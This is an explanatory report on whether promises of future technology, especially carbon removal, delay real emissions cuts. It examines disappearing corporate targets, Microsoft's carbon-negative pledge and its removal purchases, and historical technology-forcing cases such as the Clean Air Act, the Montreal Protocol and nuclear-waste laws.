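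Denmark relies on biochar for a surprisingly large part of its climate policy, according to Hougaard's study. This allows intensive livestock farming to continue, although biochar producers would have to expand output enormously and may not manage it. Researchers, companies and officials each promoted biochar for their own reasons, and together they made it easier to leave farming as it was.

The other two national studies found less evidence of delay. In Switzerland, von Rothkirch and colleagues found that officials seldom discussed which emissions are truly unavoidable, and that people answered worries about delay by saying the country needed every option. In Britain, Price and colleagues studied trade in biochar credits, but the market had hardly begun because there were no agreed standards for checking the carbon, so they could describe only a risk of future delay.

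For *Attractions of delay*, McLaren, Willis and colleagues held nine workshops in 2018 and 2019 with 66 people who work on climate policy and removal, including 21 academics, 15 people from industry and consultancy, and five from policymaking bodies. Participants discussed imagined futures in which removal had delivered less than hoped and had held back emissions cuts. Many found these futures plausible and agreed that governments had put off climate action in the past, but some struggled to accept that removal might be causing delay now.

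The workshops are good evidence of how the promise of removal might delay cuts, but they do little to show that it does, because the researchers wrote delay into every scenario and few of the participants made policy.

### Is the worry overstated, or are surveys the wrong place to look?

The experiments suggest that voters are unlikely to lose interest in cuts immediately after reading a balanced account of removal. They mostly measure the response to a single short text, so they do not rule out a slower change over years of optimistic advertising and speeches. They also do not cover decisions that ministers and companies make without consulting voters.

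Some researchers think the worry that removal will delay cuts does harm. In Andrews and colleagues' game, 99 percent of policymakers used the fix when it had a 90 percent chance of working, but only 39 percent did when the chance was 10 percent. The fix was free and could not backfire, so holding it back only made disaster more likely. The policymakers apparently expected citizens to stop paying, but citizens did not. Real removal takes money and land, so a government may have better reasons to hold back. Fulvi and Mintz-Woo (2025), in *Assessing Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies Through Transitional Justice*, argue that there is a strong case for removal within a fair transition and that treating removal as a moral hazard does not help bring about such a transition. Wagner and Zizzamia (2022), in *Green moral hazards*, think opponents of such technologies would do better to use the public's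 interest in them to draw attention to climate change.

Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* and found that conclusions depended on the method. Studies of individuals, such as surveys, tended to find little evidence that the promise of removal deters emission cuts, while studies of political and economic structures tended to find that it does. Carton and colleagues argue that studies of individuals have limited value because they leave out the industries that profit from delay.

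Wagner, whose Facebook study others often cite as reassuring, largely agrees, telling Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want" (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024). Wagner and Merk had earlier called the crowding-out of emissions cuts by solar geoengineering "clearly real" and expected vested interests to exploit it.

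The two sides disagree more about who decides climate policy than about the data. Steady public support is good evidence that the promise of removal does little to delay cuts if voters are the ones who push governments to make them. But if companies can weaken a policy that most voters support, cuts could slip without any change in survey results. The EU and Danish cases support the second view, at least for farming and land, where organised industries have a large stake in the outcome.

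The structural approach has its own weakness in that it can be hard to see what would count as evidence against it. Markusson and colleagues treat silence about the risk of delay as a warning sign, but they also treat "we need to do both" as a way of dismissing the risk. They may be right that deterrence cannot easily be "carved out" as a separate piece of evidence, but that leaves no way to tell a country where the promise of removal greatly delayed cuts from one where it caused no delay.

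Ministry files could settle some cases. If officials had drafted a measure to reduce cattle numbers, estimated how many tonnes of emissions it would save, and then shelved it when the plan relied on biochar for the same tonnes instead, the draft would show what the government would otherwise have done.

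## What happens to such pledges as their dates approach?

Even after a company's target year arrives, it is often hard to find out what became of the target. This should be easy to check, unlike what a company or country would have done without the promise of a future technology, which nobody can observe.

A company can meet its target, miss it and admit the failure, move the date back, keep the date but change what counts as success, or stop mentioning the target. A quiet revision is a change that weakens, redefines, postpones or drops a target with little or no public notice.

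### A thousand targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) gives the fullest count of these outcomes. It uses data from CDP, a non-profit that sends companies a yearly climate questionnaire. The study includes targets due in 2020 that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a company's direct emissions or the emissions from the electricity it buys. The 1,041 companies in the sample directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes in 2020, about 5 percent of the world total.

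| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

A target counts as "disappeared" if the company had reported it in an earlier year, had not yet met it, and reported no outcome by 2021. The sample excludes companies that stopped answering the questionnaire altogether. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them.

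Some of these companies had replaced the target with a stricter one. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Hyundai Motor, which moved its target years to 2030 and 2050 to match the Paris Agreement and South Korean policy. Others were falling behind. On average, the companies whose targets vanished cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years.

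Jiang and colleagues could check vanished targets for total emissions against the emissions the companies later reported, and 63 percent of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same share held for all 320 companies with vanished targets, about 200 more companies failed than the table shows, and the true failure rate was around 28 percent instead of 8.5 percent. This estimate is rough because many companies set targets per unit of output, which are harder to check from outside and may have been missed more or less often.

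The method probably overstates the companies' success for two reasons. The questionnaire relies on their own reports. Also, the 1,041 companies had 1,541 targets between them, so some had several, and the researchers counted a company that met one target and silently dropped another as having met its targets.

### Praise at the start, silence at the end

Few of the 88 companies that failed drew attention to it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Of these, 26 acknowledged the shortfall, 16 in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". All twelve companies that issued press releases about the outcome of a 2020 target had succeeded. The media covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in their own reports.

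Jiang and colleagues then compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, before and after the results came out, on share price, trading volume, environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of media coverage and rating agencies' environmental scores. The only significant penalty they found was a lower score from one rating agency for companies that had missed easy targets. Companies did benefit from announcing a target. In the 2023 version, a long-term measure of media tone rose by 1.3 percent after the announcement, and the environmental scores of two rating agencies rose by 2.1 and 3.9 percent. Investors did not react to the announcements.

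With only 88 failures, a small penalty could have gone undetected. Publicity may also matter. After newspaper headlines reported the failures of Kraft Heinz and FedEx, their shares fell about 5.8 and 4.2 percent, respectively, relative to the market over the following days. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies can't establish a pattern, and other news may have moved the shares. But if the pattern is real, investors penalize the companies that admit failure, which gives managers who notice this a reason to let the next target lapse quietly.

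In countries that require companies to disclose environmental data, 34 percent of companies had a target disappear, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under closer scrutiny may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss one. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have claimed successes that nobody checked.

Most of these targets did not depend on missing technology. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent, or roughly 3 percent a year, which most companies could attempt with more efficient equipment and purchases of renewable electricity. More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. The study therefore measures whether anyone holds companies to their promises and provides little evidence about how a missing invention affects a promise. Its energy-sector results are more relevant to harder targets, because deep cuts are difficult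 in that sector. Only two energy companies reported a failure, while about 39 percent had a target disappear. A company waiting for a technology also has a ready excuse, so there is little reason to expect stricter accountability for such pledges.

### Aircraft that are always on the way

Airlines depend on missing technology to meet their climate pledges, because newer aircraft and fuller cabins can cut emissions only so far.

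Finnair had promised to cut its emissions per unit of traffic by 17 percent between 2013 and 2020. By 2019 it was only a little over halfway and wrote in its sustainability report that the target was probably out of reach. It did not report the outcome the following year. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline had by then set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Ordinary improvements could nearly have met the modest original target, but no airline can reach net zero with the fuel now on sale.

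In July 2024, Air New Zealand withdrew its 2030 target of cutting emissions per unit of traffic by 28.9 percent from 2019 levels. It said publicly that it did so because manufacturers were late in delivering more efficient aircraft and alternative jet fuel was scarce and expensive.

In September 2020 Airbus presented three designs for a hydrogen-powered airliner and aimed to have one in service by 2035, but in early 2025 it delayed the project by five to ten years. Airliners usually fly for more than twenty years, so an aircraft that enters service in the 2040s could replace only a small part of the world's fleet by 2050. Airlines that planned around the 2035 date have lost most of the emissions cuts they expected from hydrogen before their net-zero year.

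Paul Peeters and colleagues found a longer history of this in *Are technology myths stalling aviation climate policy?* (2016). In media coverage from 1994 to 2013, they found that the industry repeatedly presented a new solution, the press played it up, and the solution then faded as another took its place. Meanwhile, traffic grew faster than fuel efficiency improved. They suspect these promises held back regulation, but the sequence of events alone can't prove it, which is also true of McLaren and Markusson's history of climate targets.

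The climate charity Possible reviewed more than fifty targets that the aviation industry had set since 2000 and concluded in 2022 that the industry had missed, abandoned or forgotten all but one. Possible campaigns for less flying, and the result depends on what it counted as a target. Even so, the success rate it found is far below the 61 percent across all industries.

### Microsoft's promise for 2030

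Microsoft made one of the most demanding corporate pledges and took the missing technology unusually seriously. In January 2020 it announced that it would be "carbon negative" by 2030, removing more carbon than it emits. By 2050 it would also remove all the carbon it had emitted, directly or through its electricity use, since its founding in 1975 (Microsoft 2020).

Microsoft's pledge covers emissions from its suppliers and customers as well as its own operations, including those from making the steel and chips in a new data centre. It allows the company to keep growing, relies on carbon removal that hardly existed in 2020, and sets no penalty for failure.

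Microsoft's *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) called the goal "a marathon, not a sprint" when emissions were already 23.4 percent above 2020. Its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) recorded a further rise of 25 percent in a single year. The company attributed this to building data centres for AI very quickly and no longer using a certain kind of renewable energy certificate.

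A wind farm can sell its electricity to one customer and a certificate for that electricity to another, which may then count its own power as clean. If the wind farm would have run anyway, the certificate lowers the buyer's reported emissions but not actual emissions. So part of the 25 percent jump came from a change in bookkeeping. The figures in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) can be used to roughly remove this effect, by replacing the reported emissions from purchased electricity with those of average power on the grids where Microsoft operates.

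| Fiscal year (ends in June) | As reported, million tonnes | With average grid power, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.9 | 16.8 |
| 2024 | 16.2 | 25.9 |
| 2025 | 20.3 | 29.6 |
| Rise, 2024 to 2025 | 25% | 14% |
| Rise, 2020 to 2025 | 58% | 77% |

On the second measure, the latest year looks better but the whole period looks worse, because certificates and clean-power contracts had kept the earlier figures low on the first. The second measure is unfair to Microsoft in one respect, since it leaves out the long-term contracts that have helped to pay for new wind and solar farms. The company estimates that emissions would have reached 34 million tonnes without four of the steps it took, including those contracts. Its revenue nearly doubled over the five years, so emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about 18 percent, but the pledge was about total emissions.

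### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft could still keep the promise by buying enough removal, and for several years it bought far more than anyone else. By April 2026 it had made 78.5 percent of all disclosed purchases of durable removal, which stores carbon for centuries or longer, according to *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026). Estimates of its share of the 2025 market range from 82 to 96 percent. Microsoft had bought 36 million tonnes, while the next-largest buyer, a group of companies called Frontier, had bought 1.8 million.

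Microsoft's own list, in *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026), is longer because it includes forests and soils. It has more than 60 projects signed between July 2023 and January 2026, for about 78 million tonnes. The contract totals below are grouped by how long the carbon should stay out of the air.

| Expected storage | Main methods | Million tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Forests, farm soils | 46.3 | 59% |
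| Hundreds of years, up to 1,000 | Biochar | 1.6 | 2% |
| Thousands of years | BECCS, buried plant waste, crushed rock, direct air capture | 30.4 | 39% |

Direct air capture makes up only about 1 percent of the carbon removal Microsoft has ordered. Most of the removal therefore doesn't depend on new technology, although it does depend on trees surviving and not burning.

The 78 million tonnes will also be delivered slowly, since many of the contracts run for 10 to 26 years. If every project delivered on time and in equal yearly amounts, the multiyear contracts would supply about 6 million tonnes a year. A separate forestry agreement for up to 18 million tonnes could raise that to about 7 million. Microsoft emitted 20.3 million tonnes in the latest fiscal year. To be carbon negative in 2030 on these contracts alone, it would have to cut its emissions by about two-thirds in five years.

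Some carbon removal projects will fail. Microsoft says that it often signs contracts two to five years before a project starts operating, and that some contracts end because the developer cannot raise the money or build the plant. So far, companies have received only about 3 percent of the durable removal they have ordered. Rink reports that buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier placed 17 percent of the orders and received 90 percent of the deliveries, which implies that those two have received well under 1 percent of what they ordered. Much of that shortfall is because the plants behind their biggest contracts are not yet running.

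### The pause

In April 2026 the climate news site Heatmap reported that Microsoft had begun telling suppliers it was pausing future carbon removal purchases. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) gave a similar account, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that in one instance Microsoft employees had given financial reasons. Days earlier, the company had signed a contract for 626,000 tonnes with a project in Saskatchewan.

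Microsoft disputed the reports. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It’s Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026), a spokesperson denied that the company was indefinitely pausing all purchases, and Melanie Nakagawa, its chief sustainability officer, said that "our carbon removal program has not ended". S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026) gives her fuller written reply, that Microsoft might at times adjust "the pace or volume" of its buying but that this was not a change in ambition. In July she told the trade publication Trellis that there had been "no change" in the company's interest in removal.

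The denial and the reports are compatible, because a company can keep its programme and existing contracts while signing very few new ones. In June, Microsoft agreed to buy about 37,000 tonnes from the Indian company Alt Carbon, according to *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat* (Servan, 2026). In August, *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante* (Loupia, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's purchases of removal credits had fallen 80 percent from the same period a year before.

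Money alone doesn't explain the slowdown very well. In the week the news broke, American biochar credits cost about $155 a tonne and forest credits about $14. At the biochar price, removing a full year of Microsoft's emissions would cost about $3.1 billion, less than 8 percent of the $41 billion it spent on AI infrastructure between April and June 2026. But nobody could sell Microsoft that much biochar removal, because all novel removal worldwide in 2025 came to a tenth of what it would need. Giana Amador, who runs an industry association for removal companies, said in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* that most projects remove thousands of tonnes a year, while a buyer like Microsoft needs millions.

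Changemakr Asia's *The math behind Microsoft’s plan to pause carbon removal purchases* offers another possible explanation, that Microsoft may already have enough credits to reach its goal. The contract list supports this only narrowly. Microsoft could perhaps save early credits and count them all towards 2030, but 78 million tonnes would cover less than four years of emissions at the present rate, and the deliveries stretch over decades.

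Nakagawa has said that the 2030 target is still feasible, and Microsoft has not changed its wording. The company has until 2030 to cut emissions, buy removals or revise the pledge. The slowdown in its purchases matters mostly because Microsoft was paying for the technology it relied on. Without new orders, developers will find it harder to raise money for plants, and fewer tonnes of carbon removal will be on sale in 2030. Rink is more hopeful because purchases by other companies grew by 151 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, though from a tiny base. He does not expect government policy to replace Microsoft's demand before 2028.

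### Other companies in retreat

Other technology companies face the same pressure. Google's emissions rose by 18 percent in its latest reported year and Amazon's by 16 percent, according to Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. In November 2026, Meta was reconsidering its 2030 climate goal as AI drove up its emissions (Barrett, 2026, *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar*).

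Companies outside technology have weakened targets too. In 2024 Shell changed its 2030 goal for cutting the carbon intensity of the energy it sells from 20 percent to a range of 15 to 20 percent, and dropped a 45 percent goal for 2035. JBS, the world's largest meat company, took the unusual step of changing its pledge's status while keeping the number and date. It had advertised net zero by 2040, but after the attorney general of New York sued over the claim, its sustainability chief told reporters that it had never been a promise.

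Technology companies often reply that AI will save more emissions than it causes, for example by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5 percent of the energy sector's total, several times what it expected data centres to emit, but it found nothing under way that would ensure such wide use. The savings would also occur in other companies' factories, and the owners would count them towards their own targets, so they would not help Microsoft or Meta become carbon negative unless two companies claimed the same tonne. As with promises of later removal, the companies are also setting present emissions against savings that may not come.

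### How common is retreat, and when is it honest?

News coverage makes retreat look more common than it is, because the press reports when a famous company drops a target but usually not when one keeps it. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2025 that 84 percent of the companies it tracked were keeping or strengthening their climate commitments. But those commitments are still in progress, and many don't fall due until 2030 or 2050. The best figure for targets that have ended is the 61 percent that Jiang and colleagues found, and it comes from a favourable group. Companies with 2020 targets had invested more in cutting emissions and attracted more media attention than others that answered the questionnaire.

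A revision isn't always a broken promise. A company that learns a fuel will arrive ten years late should change its plan, and hiding the news to protect its reputation does more harm than withdrawing the target. Microsoft's decision on certificates is a good example of honest revision. It made the company's figures look worse, Microsoft explained why, and outsiders can recalculate the result from published data. The change in its removal purchases is harder to judge, because the public learned of it from unnamed sources and Microsoft has not said how much it now plans to buy.

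A later, stricter target can look like progress while allowing more emissions for a long time. Suppose a company emits 10 million tonnes a year in 2020 and promises to reach 5 million by 2030. In 2030, having cut nothing, it replaces that promise with net zero by 2050. If it had cut steadily to meet the old target and then stayed at 5 million, it would have emitted 175 million tonnes between 2020 and 2050. Under the new plan it emits 200 million, even if it cuts steadily from 2030 and reaches zero on time. The new plan's total falls below the old one's only after 2055, and that assumes the company reaches zero, when cutting the last few million tonnes usually depends on the missing technology. A company that revised its target honestly would therefore state the extra 25 million tonnes and say what it will do about them.

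Outsiders can judge a revision only if they know it has happened. Jiang and colleagues proposed that companies announce in advance when they will publish their emissions results, as they do with profits, and that an independent body track targets that disappear. Under the first proposal, Finnair would have had to publish the result of its 2020 target on a date that reporters knew in advance.

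## When has a promise that relied on missing technology been kept?

Companies and governments have mostly kept such promises when a rough version of the technology already existed and the firms that had to supply it would lose money by failing. Finnair and Microsoft chose their own targets and could revise them with few consequences, but in the most successful cases, governments imposed the target on an industry that did not want it. Economists call this technology forcing, which means requiring a result that existing technology cannot deliver and penalizing failure.

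### Cars that had to be 90 percent cleaner

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 percent within five or six years. The limits and original dates below come from *Milestones*, a timeline by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| Pollutant | Limit, grams per mile | Original date | Limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
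| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, later for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

A carmaker could not sell a model that failed the test, and each car it sold illegally could bring a fine of up to $10,000, roughly three times the price of a typical new car.

The engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. A converter passes exhaust over a metal that speeds up the reactions turning carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. John German, a former EPA official, therefore overstated a little when he told Hagerty, a motoring publication, that the government had chosen to "mandate technology that nobody knew how to do at the time". Carmakers did not adopt Houdry's converter, and the government accused them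 of conspiring for years to keep such equipment off the market, in a case they settled in 1969.

The converter was a prototype. Lead in petrol ruined its catalyst, and nobody had tested it in extreme heat or cold. According to an article on e-mc2.gr, the Engelhard company found that converters would last if drivers used unleaded petrol, and William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, ordered filling stations to sell it. The carmakers could not have solved the lead problem alone.

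Congress had also let the EPA suspend the limits for one year if carmakers were unable to meet them, and the agency held hearings from 1972 to 1975 to find out whether they could. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this was hard to determine because the 1969 settlement barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, which left little common knowledge of what was feasible, and because each company had an interest in claiming that it could not comply. Honda weakened that claim in 1972 by showing an engine that met the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a converter.

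Ruckelshaus refused the first request for a suspension. A federal appeals court sent the decision back, and in 1973 he granted a one-year suspension but set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide. The full limits were a tenth of 1970 emissions, so the interim ones still required cuts of more than half. Most carmakers fitted converters to their 1975 models to meet the interim limits. More postponements followed, and in 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable.

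The technology therefore arrived on the original date, but the promised result came five or six years late for two pollutants and eighteen years late for the third. Cars now on the road are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). The government weakened its target several times, but it did so publicly, after hearings, and carmakers had to meet a tighter limit in the meantime.

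### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, high-income countries agreed to halve production and consumption of the gases by 1998. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban imports of products made with the gases.

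People still argue about how close the substitutes were to being ready when the protocol was signed. In some accounts they were ready, which would make the protocol an easy promise. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont, the largest producer, identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, insisted that the protocol pushed industry in directions it had recently thought impossible.

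Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, gives an account that fits both. Chemists had known of the candidate molecules for decades. Manufacturers began researching them in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no regulation coming. One candidate was already in large-scale production, but its toxicity limited its uses. For most applications, companies still had to learn to make the molecules cheaply, test their safety, and redesign equipment to use them.

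To see whether the protocol restarted that work, Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes. The comparison group was industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Relative to that group, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent after 1987 and articles by about 500 percent. A second method, which combines the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier trend, gave smaller rises of about 135 and 180 percent. Patents climbed gradually, and the rise became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the signing, patents should have jumped at once and then fallen back.

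Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, which is better evidence of success than patents, since patents measure only effort. Part of that fall needed no new chemistry, because companies could recycle the gases, use them more carefully or replace spray cans with pumps. These easy cuts brought early success while the harder research went on.

The first target was also modest. Dugoua argues that it reflected what companies thought they could manage with enough research. Once they had done some of that research, the expected cost of going further fell, and governments agreed to a complete ban in amendments of 1990 and 1992. If governments had insisted on a ban in 1987, they might have got no agreement. The substitutes included HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the protocol again in 2016 to phase them down.

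### Ten percent electric by 2003

In 1990 California required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 percent of the cars that the largest carmakers offered for sale in the state by 1998, 5 percent by 2001 and 10 percent by 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. General Motors had shown a fast electric prototype that January. A company that fell short faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each missing car. On paper the rule closely resembled the Clean Air Act.

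But the heavy lead-acid batteries gave a range of less than 100 miles, and carmakers could not extend it much by improving the rest of the car. In 1996 the state dropped the targets for 1998 and 2001 in exchange for a few thousand demonstration vehicles. It later let very clean petrol cars count towards most of the 10 percent. Carmakers sued, a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002, and the next version let companies comply for several years by jointly building about 250 fuel-cell cars. General Motors leased out roughly 1,100 of its electric cars, then took them back and crushed most of them.

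The batteries that the mandate needed came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for portable devices in 1991, and by the late 2000s they were good enough for cars. Electric and plug-in hybrid cars passed 10 percent of new sales in California around 2021, eighteen years after the original 2003 deadline. The mandate probably helped by then, since carmakers that fell short could buy credits from companies with a surplus. Tesla's first quarterly profit, in early 2013, depended on about $68 million from selling these credits.

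Whether this counts as a kept promise depends on the date used. The rule failed by its own standards, but it may have sped up the eventual result by some unknown amount. California later required all new cars sold in 2035 to be zero-emission, but in June 2025 President Trump signed a measure cancelling the federal permission it needed, and the state sued.

### The fuel that nobody collected

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the US Department of Energy promised the owners of nuclear plants that it would start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. In return, the owners paid a fee on each unit of nuclear electricity into a Nuclear Waste Fund. The promise relied on burying the fuel deep in stable rock, which engineers had designed in outline but nobody had done.

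The department has not collected any fuel under those contracts. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site, over the state's objections, but it has provided no money to develop the site for more than 15 years, according to Zaremba's *The U.S. Has $50 Billion for Nuclear Waste* (2026). About 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel sit at nearly 75 places around the country, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026). Yucca Mountain could not legally hold it all even if it opened, because the law caps the site at 70,000 tonnes.

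Unlike most climate pledges, this promise was a contract, so the owners could sue. By the end of September 2025, the Department of Energy had paid $12.2 billion in damages, $8.9 billion in settlements and $3.3 billion in court judgments, according to its *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025). The department expects to owe another $38.6 to $44.3 billion. Bureaucracy Times' *DOE's Nuclear Waste Breach* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld a further $145 million and refused to let the department subtract gains in the Nuclear Waste Fund from what it owed.

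Even a penalty of that size has not produced a repository, because taxpayers cover the damages and no official has to choose between paying them and solving the problem. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for paying claims against the government, so Congress does not vote on the payments and the department doesn't lose any of its budget. Kim Cawley of the Congressional Budget Office testified that the government had paid $565 million by 2009 (Cawley, 2009). Damages have since averaged about $700 million a year, roughly 13 times the $55 million that Congress gave the department's waste management programme in 2025.

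The estimated total cost has grown in the same way. In 2009 the department expected to owe more than $12 billion if it began collecting fuel by 2020. It now expects to owe $50.8 to $56.5 billion, and even that assumes Congress will change the law to allow temporary storage at a central site.

Finland shows that the technology was not the main obstacle. In October 2026 it licensed Onkalo, the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel, where workers will seal the fuel in copper canisters and bury it about 400 metres down. In 1983 the Finnish government had set 2020 as the starting date, so the project is years late rather than decades. The reactors' owners had to pay for the repository and build it. In the United States, the federal government took over the job, and politicians could put off choosing a site without consequences for themselves. A carbon removal pledge could fail the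 same way because it needs pipelines and storage sites as well as capture machines, and the pipeline in the American Midwest has stalled.

### Power plants with room for equipment

From 2009 Britain refused permission for any new fossil-fuel power plant of 300 megawatts or more unless the developer showed that it could add carbon capture later. The developer had to leave space on the site, identify a storage site for the carbon dioxide and a route to it, and argue that the retrofit could make economic sense. A European directive from the same year required similar assessments. Plants that passed became known as "capture-ready".

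No operator has since fitted capture equipment to a plant that Britain approved on this basis. Of the four parts of a pledge, the permit included the activity that could go ahead and the technology that would clean it up, but it set no deadline for fitting the equipment and no penalty for leaving it out. A plant that captures its carbon dioxide also costs more to run than one that doesn't.

Retrofits are technically possible. In 2014 the Canadian utility SaskPower began capturing carbon dioxide from an old coal unit at its Boundary Dam plant. Federal rules finalised two years earlier would have forced ageing coal units to close unless they met an emissions limit that only capture could achieve, and the government contributed to the cost. SaskPower later retired two neighbouring units because it decided that retrofitting them wasn't worth the expense, which also met the rule. The promise to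 cut emissions was kept either way, whereas a British plant that isn't retrofitted goes on emitting.

### Making the activity wait

Usually the activity continues and the technology comes later. Canada's rule for old coal plants comes close to reversing this order, and two laws from the 1970s reversed it completely for nuclear power.

California's legislature acted first, in 1976, days before voters rejected a stricter ballot proposal by two to one. Under California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019), the state may not certify a new reactor until its energy commission finds that a demonstrated technology exists for permanently disposing of high-level waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. Either house of the legislature then has 100 sitting days to object. The law expressly does not require an open repository, although Penn (2026), in *Why California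 Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, describes it as a ban until the federal government finds a place for the waste. Finland's licence does not satisfy the condition, because an American agency has to approve the method.

The ban blocked proposed nuclear plants. According to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), the utility PG&E had hoped for ten nuclear plants along the coast and fought the law up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1983. Hutchison's *California may drop nuclear-power plans* reported at the time that a committee of the legislature voted nine to four in 1978 against exempting Sundesert, a plant planned for the southern desert. Some of this would have happened anyway, because American utilities were also cancelling reactors in states without such a law.

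The law did nothing to bring disposal closer. PG&E wanted the ban lifted but could not build or approve a federal repository, and the federal government lost nothing when a California utility had to wait. The law also exempted four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. San Onofre has closed, but more than 1,600 tons of its spent fuel remain about 100 feet from the Pacific, according to the Office of Representative Mike Levin's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (2026).

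California's ban on new nuclear plants is still in force after fifty years, although support for it is weakening. Lawmakers now worry less about waste and more about meeting the state's goal of fully clean electricity by 2045. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill ordering an assessment of new nuclear plants, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026). The bill leaves the ban in place. Repeal might not change much, because Ralph Cavanagh, a veteran of the state's nuclear negotiations, told Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no Californian utility had shown any interest in building reactors.

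Sweden's Stipulation Act of 1977 applied to reactors that utilities were already building. Before loading fuel, the owner had to show how and where the waste could be stored with complete safety. Utilities with nearly finished reactors would lose money every month they waited, and unlike PG&E they could meet the condition themselves. They set up a joint research project and delivered a first disposal design within the year. The government then asked for more drilling to prove that suitable rock existed, and in 1978 the governing coalition fell apart over nuclear power. The utilities could fuel the waiting reactors only in 1980, after a referendum.

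By 1983 the project had produced a design known as KBS-3, with copper canisters packed in clay deep in the bedrock. Finland's Onkalo repository uses the same design. In 1984 a new nuclear law replaced the Stipulation Act. It dropped the demand for complete safety and required reactor owners to maintain a research programme that the authorities review regularly. Sweden began building its own repository in January 2025.

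The Swedish law, which is no longer in force, let reactors run for more than forty years before anyone started digging the repository. It accepted a plan, as Britain did with capture-ready plants. But the Swedish utilities remained legally responsible for the waste and paid into a disposal fund from the early 1980s, so the plan still had funding and someone responsible for it after the reactors started.

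### What separated the cases

| Case | What existed at the start | Time allowed | Who had to supply it | Who lost if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Crude converter | 5–6 years | Several carmakers and their suppliers | Carmakers |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Known molecules, one in mass production | 11 years for a 50% cut | Competing chemical companies | Producers and countries outside the treaty |
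| Californian electric cars, 1990 | Prototype car with a poor battery | 8 years for the first 2% | Carmakers, who needed better batteries | Carmakers, until the state gave way |
| US spent fuel, 1982 | Outline design | 15 years | The federal government alone | Taxpayers |
| British capture-ready plants, 2009 | Capture at small scale | No date | Each plant's operator | Nobody in particular |
| California's reactor ban, 1976 | Outline design | No date | The federal government alone | Utilities that wanted reactors |
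| Sweden's fuelling law, 1977 | Outline design | Until fuelling | The utilities | The utilities |

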